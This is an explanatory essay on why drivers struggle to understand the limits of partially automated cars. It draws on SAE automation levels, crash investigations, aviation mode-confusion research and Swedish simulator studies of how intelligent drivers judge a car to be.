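# Why drivers struggle to understand the limits of automated driving systems

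## Driving automation and what the driver is expected to know

Driving automation is hardware and software that steer a car, control its speed, or do both, for long stretches at a time. Most systems available to private buyers still need a driver to watch the road and step in when the system does not respond correctly to traffic. To step in at the right moment, the driver needs some idea of the system's limits.

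In a road test by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018), research engineer Jessica Jermakian was driving a Mercedes-Benz E-Class at about 55 mph, with the car controlling its own speed and steering and no vehicle in front to follow. The system briefly detected a pickup truck stopped at a traffic light ahead, then lost it and held its speed until Jermakian braked. On the institute's test track, an E-Class travelling at 31 mph had slowed gently and in good time for a stationary target, so experience with the car could easily have led a driver to expect it to brake for stopped vehicles. Mercedes did warn in the owner's manual that the cruise control might not brake for vehicles that were already stationary when they came into sensor range. IIHS coaches its staff to intervene without waiting for a warning, but Jermakian remarked that other drivers might be less vigilant.

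### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. It sorts systems into six levels according to who steers, who controls speed, and who notices and responds to objects and events on the road.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot cope |
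|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warnings or momentary help at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed together | Driver | Driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, under set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4, driverless automation | All the driving, within a set domain | System | System |
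| 5, full automation | All the driving, wherever a skilled person could drive | System | System |

The most important boundary for a driver is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person at the wheel is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering" (SAE, 2021). At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must stay ready to take over on request, and must also react to obvious mechanical trouble such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, which SAE International calls "high" automation, the system can bring the car to a stable stop without anyone's help.

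These are roles in an engineering scheme, and each country's law decides who is liable. According to the Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, the driver stays fully responsible at Level 2. The levels also don't describe how people actually behave. Under SAE International's definition, someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is neglecting that role.

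### The operational design domain

No current system can handle every situation that a human driver can (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*). Engineers therefore design each system for particular conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather, light and lane markings. These conditions make up its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for slow traffic on limited-access highways, in fair weather, with good lane lines and no construction.

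Who has to know where the operational design domain ends depends on the level of automation. Level 3 and 4 systems monitor the boundary themselves and do not operate beyond it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system at the boundary should either begin a manoeuvre to stop with as little risk as possible or pass control to a person who is ready for it. SAE International does not expect Level 2 systems to monitor the boundary or prevent use beyond it, and makers vary in how much of this they add.

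Ford's BlueCruise enforces some limits on where it can be used and leaves others to the driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two collisions with stationary cars, describes these limits. BlueCruise permits hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. Its hands-on mode can be used on any type of road if the lanes are wide enough, the bends are gentle enough and the lines are visible on both sides. The driver has to judge whether it is wise to use it on a given road.

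A feature also has limits within the domain it was designed for. SAE International states that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. It does not count these lapses as system failures, a term it reserves for malfunctions. In its example of a malfunction, a camera breaks, a message appears and the steering support switches off. But a car that misses a stopped truck because of its design may give no message.

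### How the car follows a lane and a leader

Partial automation combines two older functions. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, and brakes or eases the throttle to keep a chosen gap when its sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead. Lane centring uses a camera to find the painted lines and steers to keep the car between them.

Stationary vehicles are difficult for cruise control to handle, partly because of the sensors and partly because of a deliberate design choice. The system can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking sharply by mistake endangers the traffic behind. At higher speeds, it must also choose which object to respond to from further away, where errors are more likely. Ford therefore programmed the cruise control of the 2022 Mustang Mach-E so that, above 65 mph, it ignores any stationary vehicle that the sensors have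 never detected moving. Below that speed, the car may brake if the sensors identify the object as a real hazard. The software thus treats a car that has just stopped ahead differently from one that was already stationary, although both look the same to the driver.

*Limitations and Warnings*, part of Tesla's owner's manual, also cautions that the cruise control may not brake, especially above 50 mph, when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and reveals a stationary one. In 2018, IIHS tested a version of this on a track with five cars, two of them Teslas, and none hit the target.

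SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. The technology has improved quickly. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a higher-speed test, compared with only three of the first ten small SUVs. Performance still varies with the target, and not always as a person would guess. In IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, vehicles gave collision warnings in about nine of ten approaches to an ordinary car, about seven of ten to a motorcycle, and fewer than eight of ten to a school bus, a fire truck or large trailers.

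Lane centring fails when the camera can't detect the lane lines. This can happen at the crest of a hill, where the road ahead drops out of view. In the 2018 tests, a BMW 5 series failed to stay in its lane in each of its 14 valid runs over hills. In slow traffic, the vehicle in front often hides the lines, so some systems follow that vehicle instead, which may take the car down an exit ramp.

Driving assistance systems in newer cars also have problems in traffic jams. In *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring association AAA, testers logged 533 notable events and intervened in 451 of them. Poor responses to vehicles cutting in accounted for 199, or one every 8.6 miles on average. Another 151 involved poor lane centring, and in 57 the lane centring or the cruise control switched off.

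### What is on sale in late 2026

Hands-free highway driving has spread well beyond the first few brands. Besides BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, buyers can now choose Lucid, which added the function to its Gravity SUV in June after offering it on the Air (Woodard, 2026, *Lucid Gravity Gets Hands-Free Driving Assistance Software With Latest Update*). Audi has brought it to its biggest SUV, years after giving up on Level 3 (Carscoops, 2026, *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving*). British drivers can also take their hands off the wheel on motorways. McNamara (2026), in *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*, tested seven cars with driver assistance on a 37-mile route that included motorways and other kinds of road.

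Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) extends automation to city streets. According to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, it attempts to drive to a destination, follow curves, and stop at and negotiate intersections, stop signs and roundabouts. It is still a Level 2 system. The driver must still monitor the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in November in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections as places where the driver may have to intervene.

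Mercedes is about to offer something similar. Early access is due in December 2026 for selected California owners and in spring 2027 for the rest of the United States, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Users will need some care because the address-to-address system for city streets requires hands on the wheel, while a companion system allows hands-free driving on approved highways at up to 85 mph (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). The motoring press calls the new software "Level 2++", which is not a level on SAE International's scale. The Department for Transport warns that such labels confuse people about what a system can do and what they must still do themselves.

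General Motors also plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road, which would mean Level 3 or above. The feature is due to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026).

### What goes on in the driver's head

A mental model is a driver's internal picture of what the system does, how it works and when it fails. A driver who believes that cruise control brakes for anything solid has a wrong mental model. Situation awareness means perceiving what is currently happening in and around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness notices the car ahead twitch towards the lane line and expects it to swerve around something still out of view.

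A driver's trust in automation can be too high or too low. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the current situation. A driver with calibrated trust lets the car follow moving traffic but keeps a foot over the brake when approaching a red light. Overreliance means leaving the system a task it cannot do dependably. It can result from a false belief about the system or from inattention, since even a driver who knows the manual well may look too long at the navigation screen. The NTSB found overreliance in both crashes it investigated.

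Mode confusion is a false belief about which automation mode is active or what the driver and the system are each responsible for in that mode. For example, if a driver using BlueCruise in hands-free mode presses the accelerator to go past 80 mph, the system automatically switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. A driver who misses the new icon may keep their hands off the wheel until the first warning, which comes after 15 seconds. AAA (2025) asked manufacturers for more obvious alerts when a feature switches off, so that drivers know what is active.

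### Complexity, capability, reliability and apparent intelligence

Arguments about automation often treat functional complexity, capability, reliability and apparent intelligence as the same thing. Functional complexity is the number of functions, modes and conditions in a system and the ways they affect one another. Capability is how much of the driving the system can do, and reliability is how consistently it does that part correctly. Apparent intelligence is how intelligent the driver thinks the system is, regardless of what its designers built.

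SAE International considers a Level 4 airport shuttle on an enclosed course a far easier engineering problem than a Level 3 car that must handle mixed traffic and bad weather. A more complex system can also be more reliable. Hands-free systems typically have one more mode than hands-on systems, but in AAA's tests in traffic jams they went 7.2 miles between notable events, compared with 2.3 miles for hands-on systems. The cars also differed in other ways, so the extra mode may not explain the gap.

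How capable a system seems to a driver depends on what the driver has seen it do. In the 2018 IIHS tests, a Tesla Model S kept to its lane on 17 of 18 runs through curves but only 5 of 18 over hills, while the E-Class managed 9 of 17 on curves and 15 of 18 on hills. An owner who lived on flat, winding roads would have thought the Tesla much the better driver and would have had no reason to expect it to do so poorly on hills. David Zuby, then the institute's chief research officer, saw a trade-off for designers, because drivers may stop paying attention if a system seems too capable, but buyers may find it crude if its functions are restricted.

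### Hidden from whom?

A system is opaque when a person cannot work out its behaviour and limits from what they can see of it. Sometimes the manufacturer knows a limit but the driver does not. Ford's engineers chose the 65 mph threshold, but Ford did not put it in the owner's manual. Drivers may also be unaware of a limit that the manual does describe. Australian Tesla owners complained that their cars braked for no reason in tunnels, and Chesterton (2025) found that Tesla regarded this as a "known-limitation" and had covered it in the manual. Clearer instructions or a better display could, in principle, remove this sort of opacity.

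Other limits are unknown even to the manufacturer. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* lists heavy rain, tunnels and bright light among the things that can interfere with the system, and states that the list is not exhaustive. That statement might be there for legal protection, so it is weak evidence of what the engineers know. But engineers can miss limits, especially when the driving is done by networks that learned it from examples, because no engineer wrote the rule that fails. Tesla makes drivers responsible for becoming familiar with the system's limitations, which they cannot do for limits the company has not found.

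### The claim in three steps

People often claim that the more a driving automation system can do, the harder its limits are to understand, and that this makes the system less safe. This combines three claims: (a) added functional complexity worsens drivers' understanding of the limits; (b) poor understanding changes how drivers behave; and (c) that behaviour causes harm.

Any of them could be false while the others are true. New functions might leave a driver with less to learn, for instance if a car brakes for stationary vehicles and the previous model did not. A driver with a confused mental model may still watch the road out of habit or distrust. A lapse of attention causes harm only when it coincides with something the system misses, so a very reliable system could be safer overall even if its driver is more confused. Drivers who understand the limits well may also look away, and could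 then crash for reasons unrelated to complexity. A knowledge test therefore provides evidence about (a) but does not settle (c), and a crash count alone cannot show whether misunderstanding contributed to the crashes.

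## Why added functions could make limits harder to grasp

In the 1980s and early 1990s, psychologists and engineers developed the idea that adding functions to a system makes its limits harder to understand. They applied it to industrial plants and airliners, and research on driving has largely taken the idea from that work. Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024), in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, state that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to form a correct mental model of it. They cite no evidence for this, and their survey did not test it.

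The earlier writers gave several reasons. More functions can mean more modes for a driver to learn. A better system may fail so rarely that drivers get no chance to learn from its failures. Its smooth behaviour may hide what it has and has not detected. If a trained neural network does the driving, its limits may not follow any rule that could be written in a manual. A car can have some of these problems without the others. For example, a car with a single on/off button has few modes to confuse, but its failures could still be rare and hard to foresee.

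### What automation leaves to the person

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) began with the work left to people after engineers automate an industrial process. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually watches the automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires a good knowledge of how the process behaves, but automation removes the manual work through which operators used to gain that knowledge.

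Bainbridge argued that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. People also recall best what they use often. Classroom lessons without practical exercises are a poor substitute, because trainees have nothing to connect the facts to. The problem went unnoticed for a while in the first automated plants, because many of their operators had once controlled them manually and still had skills that later generations would lack.

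Most drivers still drive by hand on some trips, so they keep practising how to steer and brake. But manual driving doesn't teach them what a camera or radar fails to detect. They can learn that only from instructions, from other people or by watching the system work.

Bainbridge also described a problem of attention, which is easily confused with the problem of knowledge. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This problem would affect even a driver who knew every limit, so it is a reason to expect slow responses rather than false beliefs.

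### More modes and interactions to learn

A mode is a state of a machine in which its controls and displays work in a particular way. The user has to learn what each added mode does, when to choose it and how to leave it. If functions affect one another, the driver also has to understand their combinations. Five functions that can be switched on or off separately allow 32 combinations, and six allow 64. A function that works independently adds much less to learn, as with heated seats, which do not change how a car brakes.

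Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots coped with many interacting modes. The flight management system of the Boeing 737-300 could fly a programmed route or hold a particular heading, altitude or speed. It gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It also changed modes by itself, for example when a pilot selected a rate of climb so steep that the airspeed left its target range. The system then stopped holding that rate and switched to a different mode. A programmed descent would begin only if the pilot had also selected a lower altitude on a separate panel. Some pilots who forgot this were surprised when the aircraft stayed at cruising altitude.

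Interactions of this kind contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. There were at least three ways for pilots of that aircraft to enter "open descent", a mode in which the engines went to idle. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude they had previously set. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot had not realised the aircraft was so close to that altitude, and so did not expect the selection to change the mode. The crew discovered the mode change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

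Sarter and Woods also surveyed pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 of 887 replied. Some 45% agreed that the system still had modes or features they did not understand. Among pilots who had not flown with a computerised cockpit before, 54% agreed, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown another aircraft with one. Pilots who had trouble with the system may have been more likely to reply, but the difference between the two groups suggests that people can learn even a complicated set of modes if they use it enough.

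A simulator test suggested that experience with an automated system may not teach people how it behaves in unusual situations. Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft, and six were about to finish training for it. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The researchers then asked each pilot how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary.

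Some pilots had not known there were gaps in their knowledge. After the flight, one commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots get by with a few methods they know well and rarely face situations that would expose what they don't know. Similarly, a driver who uses lane centring only on the same stretch of motorway could be competent there without knowing how to use it elsewhere.

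Sarter and Woods did not establish that the number of modes caused the gaps in the pilots' understanding. They did not test a comparable group in a simpler cockpit, and they also blamed displays that made the system's current state hard to follow. Cars have far fewer modes than airliners, but drivers have far less training than pilots. Researchers have since looked for mode confusion on real roads in cars that offer more than one level of automation.

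A more complex mechanism can be simpler to use. An automatic gearbox contains more machinery than a manual one, but it removes the clutch pedal and the need to choose a gear. Similarly, if an automated driving system handles roundabouts reliably, the driver doesn't have to remember to switch it off before each one.

Partial improvements can make a limit less severe but more complicated. If a car never brakes for stationary vehicles, that limit is severe but easy to remember. Ford's cruise control can brake for them, but only when several conditions are met. Its driver needs to step in less often but has more to learn about when to do so.

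### Failures too rare to learn from

If people learn a system's limits by running into them, they will learn little about the limits of a system that seldom reaches them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene. Simulators could give practice with rare events that trainers knew about, but not with faults that nobody had foreseen. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for those faults.

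The cognitive scientist Donald Norman later applied a similar argument to cars. He expected that people supervising automation that nearly always worked would become complacent after seeing it work for hundreds or even thousands of hours. Someone who has watched a car brake correctly 5,000 times has good reason to expect it to do so again, but is mistaken to extend that confidence to a situation that only looks like the earlier ones.

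Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes a general "automation conundrum" in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take control when necessary. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, explains that "more automation" can mean automating more functions, using automation for longer, raising its level or having it carry out longer sequences of tasks.

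The conundrum therefore covers several changes, including adding functions, such as automatic lane changes, and making existing ones, such as lane centring, more reliable. These changes can happen separately and could affect a driver differently. The conundrum is also mainly about situation awareness. Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and lower mental engagement, none of which requires the driver to have a wrong mental model. The conundrum strongly supports the view that reliable automation makes supervision harder, but it gives weaker support to the view that added functions make limits harder to understand.

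The argument also predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical of theories that predict human performance from the level of automation, quote Price's 1985 warning about methods for dividing work between people and machines. These methods needed large quantities of data on human performance, and Price wrote that the data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". The size of the effect matters a great deal for safety because drivers' responses may worsen more slowly than the system improves.

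### A worked example

These figures are invented for illustration. Two cars each have one limit at which the driver must brake. Car A reaches its limit once per 1,000 km on average, and Car B once per 50,000 km. Each driver covers 10,000 km with the system on. If encounters with the limit occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance that a driver never has one is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of encounters over that distance.

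| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failures | 1,000 km | 50,000 km |
| Expected encounters in 10,000 km (λ) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of never meeting the failure | e^(−10), about 0.005% | e^(−0.2), about 82% |
| Assumed chance of failing to respond, per encounter | 1% | 30% |
| Expected failures without a response, per driver | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 |

Almost every driver of Car A learns about the limit by encountering it, while about 82% of Car B's drivers never encounter it. A driver of Car B would have to cover about 150,000 km to have a 95% chance of doing so. Car B's drivers therefore understand their car less well and respond much worse when it fails. Even so, 100 drivers of Car B would fail to respond about six times, compared with ten times for 100 drivers of Car A.

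Car B loses its advantage only if its drivers miss more than half of its failures, since 0.2 × 0.50 equals Car A's 0.1. This assumes that a missed failure does equal harm in both cars. If Car B's failures tend to happen at higher speeds and each missed failure does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as one in Car A, Car A is safer at the miss rates in the table. But the 1% figure makes Car A look safer than it is, because its drivers have to learn from their first encounters. If they missed the first failure 30% of the time and the other nine 1% of the time, they would be expected to miss 0.39 failures rather than 0.1.

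The number of different limits also matters. Suppose that Car B's extra functions bring 50 limits, each of which a driver meets on average once per 50,000 km. Over 10,000 km, the driver meets about ten failures, as in Car A, but about nine are of a kind the driver has never seen before. With a 30% miss rate for first encounters and 1% for repeats, the driver would fail to respond to about 2.7 of them on average. That is 27 times as many as in Car A, even though each limit is 50 times rarer.

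This last calculation assumes that drivers learn nothing about the other limits from encountering one. If they learn from a few surprises to brake whenever the car seems slow to react, they do not have to learn all 50 separately. The effect of added functions therefore depends on whether they make existing failures rarer or add a variety of new ones, and on how well drivers generalise from the failures they have seen.

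### Feedback that hides what the system has perceived

A driver might not need to experience a failure if the system gave clear signs that one was coming. Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the lack of such signs caused many of the difficulties others blamed on automation itself.

In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. This would normally have made the aircraft turn to one side, but the autopilot corrected for this until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control. Bainbridge had written two years earlier that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that people see no trend until the situation is beyond control.

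Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would still not be flying, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for a reason. Norman also described a 1979 commuter aircraft crash in which the captain became incapacitated during the landing approach. The first officer did not realise, partly because this captain rarely answered anyway. The crash involved no automation, which supported Norman's view that silence was the real problem.

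Effective feedback is hard to provide. On another flight, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by gradually turning the control wheel. The movement was visible, but nothing drew attention to it, and the crew did not notice it at first. When Norman took part in an informal repeat in a simulator, the second officer also missed it, despite having read the report of the original incident. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to make machines comment on their own state as naturally as a good crew member does, without irritating people.

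Norman's diagnosis weakens the claim that more capable systems are necessarily harder to understand. It implies that a car with many functions and good feedback could be easier to supervise than one with few functions and no feedback. Norman also thought that automation was "not powerful enough" and that its intermediate level of ability caused trouble, because it could take over ordinary work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed. On this view, either less automation or much better automation would help. He noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread through aviation. Endsley (2023) cites a review that found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation, but that count leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

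Drivers cannot see what a car has detected, which is more basic than the corrections it is making. A car that has detected a stopped truck far ahead may drive exactly like one that has not. The difference shows only when the first car brakes and the second does not, and by then the driver may have little time to react. Watching the road does not remove the uncertainty, because the driver can see the truck but not whether the car has detected it. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, which Metz and colleagues summarise, 28% of participants crashed into an object that they were looking at.

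Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, describe this difficulty for robots in general. To predict what a robot will do, people have to judge what it has perceived and therefore what it takes to be true about its surroundings. Most people know little about robots' sensors, so they have to guess.

Thellman and Ziemke (2020) studied how people make such guesses in *Do You See what I See?*, which reports four experiments with 155 participants. Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot in front of two baskets, one of which held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot, and an experimenter then moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball, and an eye tracker recorded which of its arms participants looked at before the robot moved.

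When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm expected the robot to point to the original basket, as a person who had not seen the move would. When it was transparent, four of ten expected the robot to point there, about what guessing would produce. People thus tended to assume that the robot, like a person, could not see through an opaque curtain, but they were unsure whether it could see through a transparent one.

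Participants then watched the robot point correctly when the curtain was opaque and wrongly when it was transparent, which showed that it did not see as people do. Only 26% of predictions were correct in the first trial, compared with 64% in the second and around 70% in the remaining three. Telling people about the robot's abilities helped less. In a separate experiment, 63% of predictions were correct with written information and 44% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.106), although the information helped significantly when the curtain was opaque.

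The numbers are small, and the researchers staged the responses of the robot in the videos, which had no working vision. Still, the results suggest that people can quickly work out an unfamiliar form of perception if the machine's behaviour reveals it each time. Drivers rarely have such good conditions for learning. A car may go months without needing to react to something unusual, and its perception may change with rain, glare or dirt on a camera. Some cars now display the vehicles and lane lines they have detected, which gives drivers more chances to compare the car's perception with their own.

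### Learned driving without written rules

Even with perfect feedback about what a car has detected, a driver could not always predict what the car will do next. The difficulty depends partly on how engineers have built the software.

In a conventional driving system, one program identifies lane lines and vehicles, another estimates where the vehicles are going, and others plan a path and operate the steering and brakes. An end-to-end driving network combines most or all of these jobs in one neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in camera images and other sensor readings and produces a planned path or commands for steering and speed.

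Engineers can train such a network on recordings of people driving. For each moment in a recording, the network produces a path from the sensor data, and a training program measures how far it differs from the path the human driver took. The program then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over a huge number of examples to make the differences as small as possible overall. Engineers can also train the network in simulation, with rewards for making progress and penalties for collisions.

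Nobody writes a rule about stopped trucks during this process. If the network brakes for them, it does so because training has adjusted its weights so that it brakes in response to similar images. Nobody has written down how similar an image has to be. Test drivers may find that the car brakes late for a white trailer in low sun, but they cannot tell from that alone whether the colour, the light, the angle or some combination was responsible. They could record the case in a manual, but they could not tell owners which other situations would delay braking for the same reason. By contrast, one sentence is enough to state Ford's 65 mph threshold.

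Endsley (2023) argues that an accurate mental model is even harder to form for learned systems than for traditional automation. Learned systems have no distinct rules for users to inspect, and their developers often do not know which features of a situation the systems depend on. Users have to work out from experience how the systems behave, and they often get it wrong. The behaviour can also change over time. In a car, a software update may remove a failure that the owner has learned to expect and introduce another. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, therefore suggest that drivers' mental models may need regular updates.

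Older systems differ from newer ones only in degree. Cars with hand-written rules for braking may still use neural networks to recognise other vehicles, so their makers cannot list every object the cameras will miss either. Engineers can also put firm limits on a learned network, for example by restricting it to mapped motorways or capping its speed. A manual can describe those restrictions exactly, but it cannot fully describe how the network will behave within them.

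A learned system may also drive much better than the one it replaces. It can handle situations that its engineers never thought to write a rule for, which leaves the driver fewer to manage. But its remaining failures have no simple pattern, so drivers may find them harder to predict, even if those failures do less harm in total.

Drivers need to understand the limits of partial automation because they have to deal with whatever the system gets wrong. People can use many other machines safely without understanding how they work. Few drivers could explain anti-lock brakes, but they only need to press the pedal hard. Passengers in a lift, or in a driverless taxi within its operational design domain, are not expected to take over if something fails.

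A driver can do that job without knowing each limit by watching the road at all times and braking whenever the car has not started to brake by the point where a careful person would. This rule works just as well for a learned network as for a hand-written program. Its weakness, which Bainbridge identified, is that it requires constant attention from someone who almost never has to act.

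## The Skövde simulator studies of perceived intelligence

Drivers may find it harder to keep watching the road if they think the car is clever enough to manage without them. Researchers at the University of Skövde in Sweden used a driving simulator to study whether people behave differently in a car they consider intelligent. In *The apparent intelligence of a system as a factor in situation awareness*, Thill, Hemeren and Nilsson (2014) used the term "apparent intelligence" for how intelligent the car seems to the driver.

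Apparent intelligence is a more general judgement than a mental model. A driver could consider a car highly intelligent and still know that it won't brake for a stationary truck, or think it rather stupid without knowing which situations it handles badly. Apparent intelligence is also hard to separate from trust. In the follow-up experiment reported in *Driver adherence to recommendations from support systems improves if the systems explain*, Thill, Riveiro and colleagues (2018) grouped their questions about the two together because people who trust a system may therefore credit it with more intelligence.

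### The 2014 experiment

Participants in the 2014 study had to reach a destination in the simulator using a navigation aid, and could choose between routes. The researchers varied the traffic and the type of navigational help to change how participants saw the system. Some participants received advice that included a reason.

Participants who thought the vehicle highly intelligent spent more time glancing at their surroundings through the left door window than those who rated its intelligence low. The 2014 abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of this difference, so readers cannot judge from it how strong the relationship was. Participants also wanted to know why the aid had chosen a direction, and they cared how it told them. In the 2018 paper, drivers followed the aid more often when it justified its choices, and they preferred not to receive the information as text.

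The study is weak evidence that more capable automation has limits that are harder to understand. It varied traffic and navigation advice, not the number of driving functions or modes, and neither of its main findings concerns what participants knew about a system's limits. A navigation aid can also give bad advice without endangering anyone, because the driver is still steering and braking, whereas relying on lane centring at the crest of a hill leaves much less room for error.

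The glance result doesn't fit the simple account in which people stop looking around when a car seems clever, but it doesn't refute that account either. Drivers who look through the side window may be checking for traffic at a junction, or they may feel free to stop concentrating and look at the scenery. To tell whether the extra glances made people safer, the researchers would need to know what participants were looking at and whether they noticed hazards sooner.

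### Did the rating cause the glances?

The researchers controlled which navigation aid each participant used, but not how intelligent each participant rated the car. The link between these ratings and glancing is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment.

Looking around more could instead have led people to rate the car higher, because it would have given them more chances to see that the aid's advice made sense. In the 2018 study, participants answered the questions about intelligence after driving. If the 2014 participants did the same, their ratings could easily reflect what they had seen while driving.

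Traffic could also have affected both how highly drivers rated the car and how much they looked around. Busy roads give a driver more to look at through the side window and give a navigation aid more chances to be useful. Comparing only people who drove in the same traffic would remove this problem, but those people could still differ in other ways. For example, someone who enjoys new technology might both rate the car highly and feel relaxed enough to look around.

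In a better test, all participants would see the same car behave in the same way, but a randomly chosen half would be told that the car was highly intelligent. If that half looked around more than the other half, the description would be the likely cause.

The 2014 study gives some support to the narrower idea that drivers act on the intelligence they attribute to a system rather than the intelligence its designers gave it. Based on that study, the 2018 paper suggests that drivers' willingness to follow advice may depend on the abilities they think the system has. Explanations can also make bad advice more attractive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Digital Driving Advice Can Help Motorists Go Green*, participants in an earlier study by Thill's group preferred vehicles that justified their recommendations, even when those recommendations were wrong and led into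 heavy traffic.

Thill told the association that people may attribute mental states to machines that have none, and that this seems to help them interact with the machines. He also warned that it could lead to dangerous overtrust, for example if drivers of partially automated cars believe the car can do something it cannot.

### How a later paper cites the study

Some later researchers cite the 2014 study for claims that its abstract does not report. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) cites it for the claim that overreliance on automation can reduce vigilance and monitoring, and so impair situation awareness and raise the risk of accidents. The paper cites it again, alongside another study, for the idea that experiencing system failures can make drivers see more risk and become more aware.

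Both statements may well be true, but the 2014 abstract mentions neither accidents nor system failures. If anything, its glance result is evidence against the first statement. A reader who knew the study only from this paper would think it had shown that overreliance makes drivers less watchful.

The citations appear in a review of earlier work, and Avetisyan and colleagues' own experiment did not depend on them. They trained a model to predict drivers' self-reported situation awareness from signals such as eye movements and heart rate. They also came closer than the Skövde group to controlling what participants believed about the car, by randomly assigning them to watch videos of automated vehicles either malfunctioning or detecting hazards that a human might miss. However, those who saw the malfunctions then drove in fog and the others drove in sunshine, so the weather could explain any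 difference between the groups.

### Justified advice in the 2018 study

The Skövde researchers next turned to eco-driving, which means driving in ways that save fuel, such as changing up a gear early or taking your foot off the accelerator well before a red light. Thill and Riveiro (2015), in *Situation awareness in eco-driving*, had argued that drivers need to be aware of eco-driving advice without it interfering with anything important for safety. The system must therefore be aware of the traffic to time its advice well. They suggested a head-up display, which shows information in the driver's view of the road.

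In the 2018 experiment, participants sat in a real Volvo S80 surrounded by seven screens and drove for about ten minutes to a fictional place called Nusseboda. The researchers recruited 133 people and excluded ten from the analysis, including two who had treated the experiment as a racing game. Most participants were students or staff at the university, and 75 of the remaining 123 were under 30. The researchers told them only that the experiment was a test of future head-up displays, to avoid encouraging them to obey the advice.

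Every participant had a navigation system, and about two-thirds also had an eco-driving system. The basic version of each displayed an icon for the recommended action. The justified version added a short reason, such as "Red traffic light" or "Avoid queue", and awarded one to three stars based on how quickly the driver reacted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to six combinations of the systems, with 19 to 22 people in each.

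At one T-junction, the navigation system recommended a different road from the one the signs indicated. About 75% of drivers with basic navigation followed the system, compared with over 95% of those with justified navigation. At a roundabout where the system and signs also disagreed, nearly everyone followed the system, whichever version they had. The researchers thought this was because the signs stood only outside the roundabout, so drivers inside it had nothing to compare the advice with.

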